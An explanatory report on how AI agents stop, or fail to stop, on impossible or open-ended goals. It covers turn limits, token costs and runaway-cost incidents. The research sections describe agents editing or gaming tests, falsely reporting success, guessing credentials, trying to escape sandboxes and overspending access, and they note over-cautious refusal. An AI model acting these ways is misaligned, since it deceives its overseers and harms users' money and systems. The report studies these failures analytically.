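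Instead, the software sends Claude a check-in after 30 minutes, another an hour later and a third two hours after that. At each one, Claude is supposed to read the output, keep waiting if the work is progressing, and fix or stop anything that is stuck. The Goldbach program is always progressing, so Claude keeps waiting. In an interactive session, Anthropic limits these check-ins to three until the user writes again. Claude therefore stops using tokens about three and a half hours after the search began, but the program keeps running on the user's machine.

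For background work, Hermes has a fourth verdict, "wait", which suspends the goal until a process finishes or gives a signal, or until 30 minutes have passed. The normal cycle then resumes.

A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict because of a network fault or a malformed reply. Hermes then continues, so that a broken judge cannot halt useful work. Nous Research describes the turn limit, 20 by default, as "the real backstop". The Goldbach search would normally end at that limit too, when Hermes pauses the goal after 20 turns of "continue" verdicts.

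Claude Code has other ways to stop without a verdict. If the credit balance is empty, it clears the goal. If the server is overloaded, it retries three times and then pauses. If Claude answers the judge for several turns in a row without using a tool, the software returns control to the user with the goal still set. That last rule, like the similar one in Codex, catches an agent that has stopped working but not one that works every turn without getting closer to the goal, because checking another billion numbers counts as activity.

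### When "impossible" is justified

A judge can justify a verdict of "impossible" if something in the conversation rules out success on every later turn. A request for two odd numbers with an odd sum is an easy case, because a one-line proof shows that no such pair exists.

Arithmetic can also be enough to show that a condition is unreachable. Suppose the condition is to check every even number up to 10³⁰, and the log shows a speed of a billion numbers per second. The task is decidable because it has a fixed number of steps, but it would take about 16 trillion years. Even a program a million times faster would need 16 million years, so the judge would not have to consider modest speedups.

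A verdict that a task is blocked can stop being true. An agent without the server's password cannot publish the update, but it can once someone sends the password. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict clears the goal, so the user would have to set it again. Hermes's corresponding verdict, "blocked", pauses the goal and lets the user resume it, which suits a missing password better. In both systems the judge relies on the agent's account of what it tried, so it cannot find a permitted way in that the agent overlooked.

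With an open conjecture, the judge has no comparable evidence. Ruling that the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can never succeed would require establishing that the conjecture is true. If the task were to prove the conjecture, "impossible" would mean that no proof exists, and therefore that the conjecture is false or independent of the axioms. Nobody has established any of this, and a small model cannot do so by reading a log of failed attempts. The verdict would be sound only if the agent itself found the missing argument. For example, a valid proof of the conjecture in the conversation would justify ending the search for a counterexample.

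The judge could still reasonably guess that no counterexample exists. By the usual estimate of how common primes are, an even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ should be the sum of two primes in more than a quadrillion ways, and the expected count rises for larger numbers. A counterexample would have no such sum. A guess that no proof exists would have much less support, because it would rest mainly on failed attempts. A judge that had read only Claude's abandoned first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis could have returned "impossible", though a later effort with Claude produced a proof in November 2026.

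Claude Code records a goal as "failed" whether the judge's verdict was based on a proof or a hunch, and only the judge's stated reason shows which. An accurate verdict on the Goldbach search would be "not met, and further turns are unlikely to help", but none of these systems offers that option. A judge that assesses further searching as a waste of money must either let the search continue or call the goal impossible.

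### The case for and against plain cutoffs

A cutoff avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the task or explain why the agent has failed. The software stops after 20 turns, even if the model reports that it is one turn from success and the judge agrees. The user knows the maximum number of turns in advance, and the limit still works when the judge is broken or mistaken. In the Goldbach search, where every correct verdict is "not yet", either a cutoff of this kind or a person has to end the run.

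A cutoff applies regardless of the task, which is also its main weakness. It can stop a nearly finished proof as readily as a hopeless search, and a default limit allows as much work on a trivial script as on a proof that would be worth months of effort.

Developers also learn little about what went wrong when a run reaches its limit. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the error often means an infinite loop, but complex graphs may hit the default limit "naturally". For complex graphs, the suggested fix is to raise the limit, and the example uses 1,000. If the developer misjudges the cause and the agent is in a loop, raising the limit from 25 to 1,000 lets it run 40 times as long.

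An abrupt stop can also lose finished work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer on OpenAI's forum describes agents that hit the turn limit while calling tools. Some of the work appeared to be complete, but the developer could not retrieve the last tool result. OpenAI's library now lets developers supply a function that returns a prepared message instead of the error. The reply to nirgi recommends saving the agent's state after each step so a developer can read the partial results or resume with a higher limit.

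That reply also separates two purposes that a single limit often serves. A limit on model calls or tool calls should reflect the product's budget of money and time. The limit on super-steps should be five to ten times higher than the longest expected run, so that it stops only a runaway bug. A user who runs the Goldbach search this way still has to decide how much money and time to spend on it, but no longer depends on a default that somebody else chose for every task.

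How the software classifies a run that reaches its limit also matters. OpenAI's newer guide to its library, also titled *Running agents*, groups turn limits with tool errors as failures and treats a request for human approval as an expected pause. Hermes pauses at its limit and shows the user how to continue. A pause makes more sense for an open-ended search, because running out of turns is the most likely outcome and doesn't mean anything has broken.

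### Limits the software enforces and limits the model is told about

A turn limit can be a rule in the software or, as in Claude Code's /goal, a sentence in a prompt. Anthropic advises users who want to bound a run to add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude reports its progress against the clause in the conversation, which the judge uses to decide whether the run continues. The software keeps its own count of turns for the status display, but the judge relies on the conversation. If Claude loses count, the judge may let the run continue past turn 20.

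The clause can also produce a misleading record. When the Goldbach search reaches turn 20, the judge can end it only with "met" or "impossible". The condition was to find a counterexample or stop after 20 turns, so "met" is the natural choice. Claude Code would then record the goal as achieved, although the agent found no counterexample.

Hermes counts turns in software and pauses the goal at turn 20, whatever the model writes. Resuming the goal resets the counter to zero, so a user who resumes five times has allowed 120 turns, possibly without ever deciding that the search was worth that many.

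Codex goals combine a limit that the software enforces with one that depends on the model's compliance. In the version that erbanku describes, the software starts no new turns once the token budget has run out, but it only instructs the model to wrap up the current turn. The software still counts the tokens used in the rest of that turn, but a model that doesn't follow the instruction can exceed the budget.

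OpenAI later began adding a stricter budget for the whole session. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this budget can abort a turn and covers the main agent and all the sub-agents it starts. An agent therefore cannot get around the limit by handing the Goldbach search to ten sub-agents.

The software also tells each agent how much of the budget is left. In *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, Vaughan (2026) gives the example of a reminder that 42,000 tokens remain in the shared session budget. The model can respond by stopping early, searching more coarsely or condensing its notes. In the Goldbach search, the agent can write down the range it has checked before the software cuts it off. If it starts another block of numbers instead, the software still ends the run when the budget runs out, but the user may have to work out from the log how far the search got.

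## How unfinished runs use up money and computing time

Each turn of a Goldbach search costs more than the last, even if the agent does the same amount of work. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent software resends the whole transcript each time, including the instructions and every earlier command and result. The provider bills all of it as input, so the cost depends on the number of model calls rather than the number of turns.

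Suppose the first call sends s tokens and each call adds a tokens to the transcript. The input over n calls is then

ns + a × n(n − 1)/2.

In a long run the second term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square of n.

*GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026 as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, and each call adds 1,000 to the next call's input, of which the model writes 300 and the search program returns 700. The input for the first call costs 5 cents, while the input for the 400th call is 409,000 tokens and costs about $2.05. A run of 100 calls costs $31 in total. A run of 400 calls costs $423, of which less than $4 is for output tokens.

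### What changes the growth

Most providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the values the model computed for text it has already processed, and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. In *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, Relux Works, a small software firm, analyses its own logs. It reports that OpenAI charges 10% of the normal rate for cached input, and that 97.8% of the input tokens in its Codex sessions came from the cache.

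In the example, caching reduces the cost of 400 calls from $423 to $47, but quadrupling the number of calls still multiplies the cost by about eleven. In July, OpenAI's Luna cost a twenty-fifth as much as Sol, so using it would divide every figure by 25, but a run twice as long would still cost far more than twice as much.

With compaction, the software replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, so later calls resend less text and the cost grows more slowly. If it does this after every 100 calls and keeps the instructions plus a 10,000-token summary, each further block of 100 calls costs about $5 with caching, however long the run has lasted.

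| Model calls | No caching | Caching | Caching and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $31 | $4 | $4 |
| 200 | $111 | $14 | $10 |
| 400 | $423 | $47 | $20 |

The drawback of summarizing is that it loses detail. If the summary of a long proof attempt omits an approach that failed, the agent may try it again, using more money and computing time.

Retries raise costs. A failed command leaves its error message in the transcript, and every later call resends it. A retry also costs as much as any other call at that point in the run, so without caching, a retry at call 400 costs about forty times as much as one at the start.

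Some retries are invisible to the user. On 25 June 2026 developers noticed that a single message could exhaust their Codex allowance. Huxiu's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the drain to several faults acting together, including repeated background retries, needless subtasks and automatic code reviews that ran too often. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours. According to Huxiu, failed and timed-out Codex tasks use up tokens even when they produce nothing, a loss developers call "ghost quota".

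Sub-agents could in principle make a run cheaper, because each starts with a short transcript. Four sub-agents making 100 calls each would cost $123 without caching, against $423 for one agent making all 400. In practice, sub-agents tend to do more work in total, and each has to read the background material for itself. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, estimates that a standard Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, and that one with four sub-agents on the same task uses 300,000 to 900,000. OpenAI advises developers they can instruct the model to start sub-agents only where the extra tokens would improve the result. That is hard to judge in a counterexample search, because ten sub-agents may find a counterexample sooner if there is one but will only spend the money faster if there isn't.

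### Why failed runs dominate the bill

A run that cannot succeed continues until something, such as a cutoff, stops it. Suppose an agent takes on 100 tasks with caching and a cutoff of 400 calls per task. It completes 80 of them in 100 calls each, and the other 20 run to the cutoff. The failures account for half of the calls but 73% of the money, because later calls in a run cost more.

Relux Works found a similar imbalance in its own use of Codex. Between July and September 2026, the firm ran 3,808 sessions, which took in 59.2 billion input tokens. The 52 sessions that used /goal consumed half of those tokens. These figures don't separate failed runs from successful ones, and people presumably save /goal for their larger jobs. But one session showed that some of the excess was waste.

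### An agent that was only waiting

In that session, an agent had handed work to several sub-agents and had nothing to do until they finished. The task was feasible and the work was under way, but Codex started each new turn 0.03 seconds after the previous one ended. It counted waiting as legitimate only if the model had checked on a running process, and by default it supplied a tool for pausing only to GPT-6 Astra. The agent ran on a different model, so it checked, ended its turn and had to check again.

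This happened 173 times in 48 minutes, and each new turn reprocessed between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens. Codex stops after a turn without tool calls, but every check on the sub-agents was a tool call, so the loop continued until the model provider refused further requests.

Relux Works estimates that, across its archive, an hour of waiting used 83 to 188 million input tokens, when half a million would have been enough. At Sol's list prices, with the same share of tokens cached, that would cost roughly $50 to $113 instead of 30 cents. The firm had a $200-a-month subscription with a weekly limit, so it mostly lost working time. Over the summer it hit that limit fifteen times, typically within a day.

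### An agent that could not repair a record

The accounting agent comes closer to an unreachable task. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. It is the headline case in Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in more detail. An unnamed global financial-services company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came to a record with a corrupted empty value and called a formatting tool to handle it, but the tool failed.

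From then on the agent kept trying to force a correction. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases. Churchill does not say whether the calls went to a model or another paid service. The average of about $3.30 a call would be high for a model, even with a long transcript. Somebody eventually caught the loop, and the company presumably paid the charges.

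With a broken tool and a missing value, the agent probably couldn't have succeeded, however often it tried. It had no rule for stopping when the tool failed and no limit on its spending. Churchill recommends a cap that the software checks before each paid call and a rule that an agent hands any error it can't resolve to a person. At the average price, a cap of 200 calls would still have allowed about $670 of futile attempts, and someone would still have had to work out what had gone wrong. If the agent had handed over the record after the tool failed, it would have spent almost nothing, and a person would have known which record to repair.

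### An agent that rented too many servers

In May 2026 an agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 while trying to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026), a network engineer who followed the events from the DN42 side, gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, saying that its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key would expire. They told it to read the registration guide.

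The user had given the agent full access to AWS, which rents out servers by the hour. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second and chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When a deployment failed, the agent ran it again, and each attempt left more servers running. According to Cross, these duplicates made up most of the bill.

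The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours. Billing alerts lag about a day behind spending (InfoQ, 2026), so an alert might not have come any sooner. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked DN42's members for donations.

One version of this task was unreachable. Lan Tian's post discusses how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ internet addresses. Even at 20 gigabits per second, sending one packet to each address would take more than 10²¹ years. But the network can be indexed without trying every address, and the bill came from oversized and duplicated servers. The incident is therefore a case of growing scope and missing limits, with little bearing on impossible goals. It also shows a gap in token budgets, which would not have included the cost of the servers.

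A spending limit would have reduced the damage in all three cases, but only the accounting agent seems to have been stuck on something it could not do. The waiting agent needed a way to pause, and the scanning agent needed someone to approve its choice of servers. Better judgement about whether the task was possible would not have prevented the waste in those two cases.

### Costs that somebody else inflates

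Lan Tian describes how some DN42 members tried to make the scanning agent more expensive to run by wasting its paid network traffic and catching it in "tarpits", traps that feed automated visitors endless worthless text. In the January 2026 paper *Beyond Max Tokens*, deliberate interference raised the cost of a single query by up to 658 times while the agent still completed its task, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026). A stop check that tests only for success would not detect the extra cost.

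OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the broader problem "unbounded consumption". The term covers applications that let someone use a model without adequate limits, whether an attacker is driving up the bill or an agent is stuck in a loop. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows* reports that unbounded consumption ranks sixth in OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The rank reflects how seriously OWASP takes the risk and doesn't measure how often it occurs.

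### How few cases are on record

Counts of actual incidents are small and hard to interpret. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or took unauthorised actions in its user's name. The text classes 19 of them as financial harm, but the chart shows 10. Both figures include trading agents that lost their users' capital as well as runaway bills, so the number of runs that went on too long must be smaller.

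Many of the people who publish these cases also sell a remedy. Mandiant and Cyera sell security services. Relux Works offers to set up agents for clients, and it has not published its logs. These companies have a reason to publicise expensive failures, but a company that has just lost $50,000 to a loop may not want to report it. The published cases therefore can't show how common such losses are or what a typical one costs.

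Details also change as a story spreads. Cross identifies Lan Tian as the operator who received the AWS bill, but Lan Tian's post is about somebody else's agent. The same article says that the agent "resisted shutdown", but it describes the agent carrying on while strangers tried to distract it, and the agent stopped when its operator shut it down.

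## What models do when a task cannot be done

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice, but somebody has switched off the payment tool. The agent may correctly report that it cannot pay. It may report that it has paid, which is a false completion. Or it may keep trying other tools until a cutoff or a person stops it; without either, it would never stop. If the tool does work, the agent may still wrongly report that it cannot pay, giving up on a task it could have done.

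Reducing one of these errors can increase another. Suppose a new instruction cuts false completions on impossible tasks from 50% to 10%, but also makes the agent give up on 5% of the possible tasks it would have solved. If 10 tasks in 1,000 are impossible, the instruction prevents 4 false completions and loses about 50 solved tasks. If 500 are impossible, it prevents 200 false completions and loses 25 solved tasks.

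A test set made up only of impossible tasks would not reveal that loss, because an agent that always stops would get a perfect score. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test that presents confusing evidence about a failing job, where the right response is always to take no action. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than the newer Mythos 5, and Anthropic attributes this to Opus 4.7's greater reluctance to act, not to more thorough investigation. A test needs to include possible tasks as well to distinguish caution from judgement.

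### Coding tasks that no correct program can pass

The most detailed experiment on false completion is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025). It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real open-source software, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. The researchers had a model alter the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, a test requires a wrong value, such as 5 when the specification requires a function to return 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered task whose tests still passed with the known correct repair or with no repair at all.

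The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions forbade editing and told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. A correct program fails the altered tests, so an agent that passes must have violated the specification or tampered with the tests. Zhong and colleagues could therefore count false completions without judging the agents' intentions.

Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, or that counted calls and returned a different answer the second time. In one task, GPT-5 wrapped a value in an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both succeeded.

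GPT-5's rate depended heavily on the tasks and the conditions:

| Tasks | Conditions | False completions by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions and an option to abort | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
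| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with strict instructions, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-4.1 passed so rarely that the researchers had only 13 of its runs to classify. Newer models have replaced all three models, so these rates are out of date.

Models could abort by using a set phrase that asked for human help and ended the run at once. Without this option, a failed submission led to feedback and another attempt, up to ten in all. The option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Success on the original, possible tasks fell only slightly, so the option seldom made models give up on tasks they could solve.

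Averaged over the models, repeated feedback raised success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised false completions on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated false completions but lowered success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that success and prevented agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code for particular test inputs.

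These rates are weak evidence of whether agents keep trying endlessly. A run that never passed may have ended with a correct report, or the agent may have used up its attempts without recognising the contradiction. The 46% of GPT-5's conflicting SWE-bench runs that did not pass include both outcomes.

The results also bear on agent software that uses a second model as judge. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to read the transcripts and identify the false completions. The models caught 86% to 89% of them on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case the judge missed, the agent had justified violating the specification as "backward compatibility".

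### Missing tools and missing passwords

In a newer test, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing tools the agent needed. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, they had three models solve tasks with a fixed set of tools, noted which tools appeared in every successful run, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks to compare with 2,327 original ones. Each model first had to judge whether the task was feasible, and reply with an explicit stop signal if a required tool was missing.

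All nine models in the main comparison often kept working on tasks that could not be done. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, continuing on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9%. Runs that continued used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. Models that were better at the original tasks were not always better at stopping. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most original tasks, 59.6%, but continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 51.1% of the original tasks.

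In runs classed as "continued", some models suggested outside services the user could try, which is unhelpful but not dishonest, while others produced an answer. In 91 of the 100 continued runs that the researchers read, the model gave a final answer without calling any required tool, perhaps because it had memorised answers from public test sets. The paper also tabulates how many impossible tasks each model "correctly completed", but those counts equal the number of continued runs for every model and dataset, so they cannot show how many answers were right.

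Having one model plan and another carry out the plan helped a great deal, and the best pair continued on only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the tools it needs first, which reveals early on if one is missing. But part of the improvement may be excess caution. Human annotators checked 283 of the supposedly impossible tasks and found that 15 (5.3%) could still be done with the remaining tools. If that share holds for the whole set, a pair that stops on 97.4% of the tasks must be giving up on some it could have done.

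*CURA* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, is designed to avoid both giving up on feasible tasks and persisting with impossible ones. Its planning prompt includes a warning that a task may need software, hardware or a paid extension that does not exist on the machine. If the planner suspects this, it records the reason but still writes a plan. The agent that carries out the plan must make a real attempt before confirming that the task is infeasible. According to the prompt, raising the suspicion early is better than "discovering it 40 steps in".

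In 2026, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen but supplied no password, according to its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September. The useful response would have been to ask for the password. Every production Claude model tried to obtain or guess credentials in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the login in about 20% of runs.

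The same document reports much lower rates of false completion across training as a whole. In 0.18% of training runs, a classifier built to flag only clear-cut cases found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what the model had done. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same environments was 0.59%. These rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, because the training runs are not a collection of impossible tasks, but they suggest that newer Claude models misreport their work less often.

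Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the blind spots of its behavioural audit. Some audit scenarios asked for something a model could not do without leaving its sandbox, the isolated computer it runs on. Models sometimes tried to escape in these scenarios, but none succeeded during the audit. Mythos 5.1 tried about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic says many other impossible scenarios still need testing.

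### Questions that cannot be answered

Missing information causes similar trouble in a single question. If someone asks how long a tank takes to empty at 3 litres a minute without saying how much water is in it, the right reply is to point out the gap. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested such questions on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. Their responses were two to four times as long as their responses to complete questions, and the extra length did not help them identify the gap. Models without this training gave short answers and quickly pointed out what was missing.

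The reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early, then went back to the question, guessed what the user meant and started again. A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), also found that such models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to report when one is not.

Declining to give a definite answer is called abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention in 20 models on 20 datasets, using questions with unknown answers, false premises or too little detail. Larger models were hardly better, and training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

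The 2026 evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Cheng and colleagues compared three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning cut the rate of continuing on impossible tasks by 14.6 percentage points for the two smaller models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. The increase occurred because the largest model tended to offer workarounds with reasoning on, whereas with reasoning off it reported that it lacked the tool. The two results don't directly conflict, since a model can check a list to see whether a tool is missing but has no such list for premises.

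When a model abstains less often, it may give more incorrect answers as well as more correct ones. Anthropic found this with Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on a test of factual knowledge without web access. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The test adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and gives zero for abstaining, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. In the software verification competition, that chance had to be above about 94%.

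### First Proof

When a system falsely claims to have completed a mathematical proof, an expert can take days to detect the error. In February, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten research questions whose answers the organisers had proved but not published. All ten were therefore solvable, though perhaps not by a given system in the week before the answers came out. A system that could not find a proof should have said so.

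The Sociable reports that when a maths challenge's organisers tested GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. Scientific American described most of the public submissions as "very convincing nonsense".

OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. It also submitted attempts at all ten problems, and its chief scientist first said that six had a high chance of being correct. The company then withdrew its claim for problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted on 20 February, gave the number as "at least five", with several others still under review.

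The counts of two and five are not comparable, because OpenAI staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer versions of some proofs after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. There is no official count either. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers did not grade the first batch or enforce rules on participation.

The second batch of problems was graded in June. Scientific American reports that the entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems built by university groups, and that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review the answers. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. This is a large improvement in a few months, but the number of problems solved doesn't measure honesty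 about failure, because neither a wrong proof nor an admission of failure adds to it.

### Why models claim success they have not had

Training can reward the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic check rewards the attempts it accepts. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some computer tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and that attempts that guessed common passwords or created new access keys earned more reward. The same behaviour then appeared in tasks without this flaw. An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments either rewarded workarounds or made them possible. Anthropic removed these environments only from later training runs, so the September results don't show how the model would have behaved without them.

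Models from different developers also behave differently when a task is impossible. A small replication, *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, found that GPT-5-mini consistently cheated once a task became impossible, while Llama-4-maverick rarely did. A weaker model may be worse at cheating, but size alone cannot explain how models behave, because Cheng and colleagues found opposite trends within two model families. Larger Qwen3.5 models stopped more reliably on impossible tasks, while the largest Llama 3.1 model stopped less reliably than the next largest.

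Experiments show that instructions also affect what models do. In ImpossibleBench, changing the wording or offering a way out made a large difference to how the same models behaved on the same tasks. Requests that say "Don't give up", like those Goldberg describes for open mathematical problems, discourage models from stopping. But instructions don't explain all of the models' behavior. Claude Opus 4.1 made little use of the way out, and the replication found cheating even where the prompt explicitly prohibited it.

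Some false completions may come from the model misjudging what it has achieved. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the model used rough calculations and excuses to conclude that it might have succeeded. Among the many models compared, the ones that cheated more on agent tasks also more often invented answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that does not exist. The study treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, because a developer's priorities could cause both.

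Better self-assessment would not be enough to prevent every false report, because in some cases the model seems to judge its work correctly and misreports it anyway. While reviewing the training of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model had treated its answer to a visual puzzle as a guess in its private reasoning but told the user about an analysis it had never done. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that one game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running code. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described the passage as invented.

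Unclear instructions probably explain some of the passes, but not most of them. The loosest wording in ImpossibleBench told agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, and an agent might also take a single altered test for a late correction to the specification. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the wording no longer mentioned passing the tests, and no reading of the user's wishes fits two contradictory results for the same input. With the strict wording, which told the agent exactly what to do, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

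An agent can also use ambiguity as an excuse. *Why do models task game* asked models to make a web chart load in under 150 milliseconds. A local check measured the speed and compared the chart with the original, but the automatic review no longer ran that check. The models were told to mark the work ready if they met the target and to undo their changes if they didn't. They were also told that the target "should be doable", though most models met it only about one time in three.

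In one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro twice undid changes because they altered the chart. Later it reached 143 milliseconds with a version whose output matched only 7.7% of the original. In its reasoning, it noted that the automatic review would not catch this and added, "The instructions don't explicitly say the output must match." It marked the work ready without mentioning the altered chart. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, but in the same study, changing what the model believed about oversight changed how often it cheated. A misunderstanding of the task would not explain that effect.

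## What happened when agents were given open conjectures

The researchers who built the tests of impossible tasks knew which tasks were impossible. Nobody knows this about open conjectures, but in 2026 people at OpenAI and Anthropic set agents to work on them, in one case on about 4,000. Accounts of five of these efforts show how long the agents worked, what ended the runs and how much the companies left out.

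### An order to keep going

The cycle double cover conjecture is about fifty years old and concerns graphs, which are points joined by edges. A "bridge" is an edge whose removal would split a connected piece of a graph in two. The conjecture says that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops that together run along each edge exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces work, because each edge borders two faces. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* reproduces the model's instructions in full.

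The prompt let the model use up to 64 agents at a time and required it to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". It set no maximum, though agent software normally does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model finished in about one hour, so the minimum never took effect.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the effort the problem needs. Models often try to avoid looking for a new proof by pointing out that people have not found one. The prompt forbids the model from answering that the conjecture is open or searching the web to check whether it is.

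The rules cover when to abandon an approach, but not when to abandon the conjecture. If an approach stalls at a missing step as hard as a theorem in its own right, the lead agent must mark it as blocked and may put more agents on it only if someone proposes a new mechanism. Most agents don't know which approach is currently in favour, so that they don't all drift towards it, and others look for errors in every candidate proof. These rules limit the waste on any one idea.

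The instructions conflict on what the model should do if it finds no proof. Under one passage, it should report its strongest partial result and the exact remaining gap if no proof survives the checks. Another passage forbids partial results and requires a complete proof before the model returns. The eight-hour clause implies the model may give up after eight hours. Without a proof, it could have stopped at hour eight or continued until somebody at OpenAI intervened, and either would have followed part of the prompt.

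The prompt also told the model to assume that a proof existed, though nobody knew at the time whether one did. If the conjecture had been false, some finite graph would have been a counterexample, and a computer could have confirmed it by trying every combination of loops. The prompt did not clearly allow a model that found such a graph to report it. Such assumptions are often wrong. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) looked at 300 leading open problems and found that about a third of the recent solutions were disproofs, for both people and AI systems.

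The prompt document doesn't state the cost of the run, the number of earlier attempts, or whether OpenAI had given similar instructions for other conjectures without getting a result.

### Ten results without a count of attempts

On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection" and credits the arguments to an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model at the time. The announcement doesn't include the instructions given to the model or mention any limit on its effort.

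Even the cost is unclear. According to the announcement, the tokens needed for the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Read literally, that is about $200 per problem, but Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on an anonymous rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, for a success rate of 2%. If the rumour is right and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each solution really cost 50 times the advertised figure. That would be $10,000 on the literal reading and $100,000 on Willison's. Both are still cheap for a problem that had resisted people for ten years, but someone planning to hand an agent one such problem would want to know that the likeliest return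 on the first $200 or $2,000 is nothing.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

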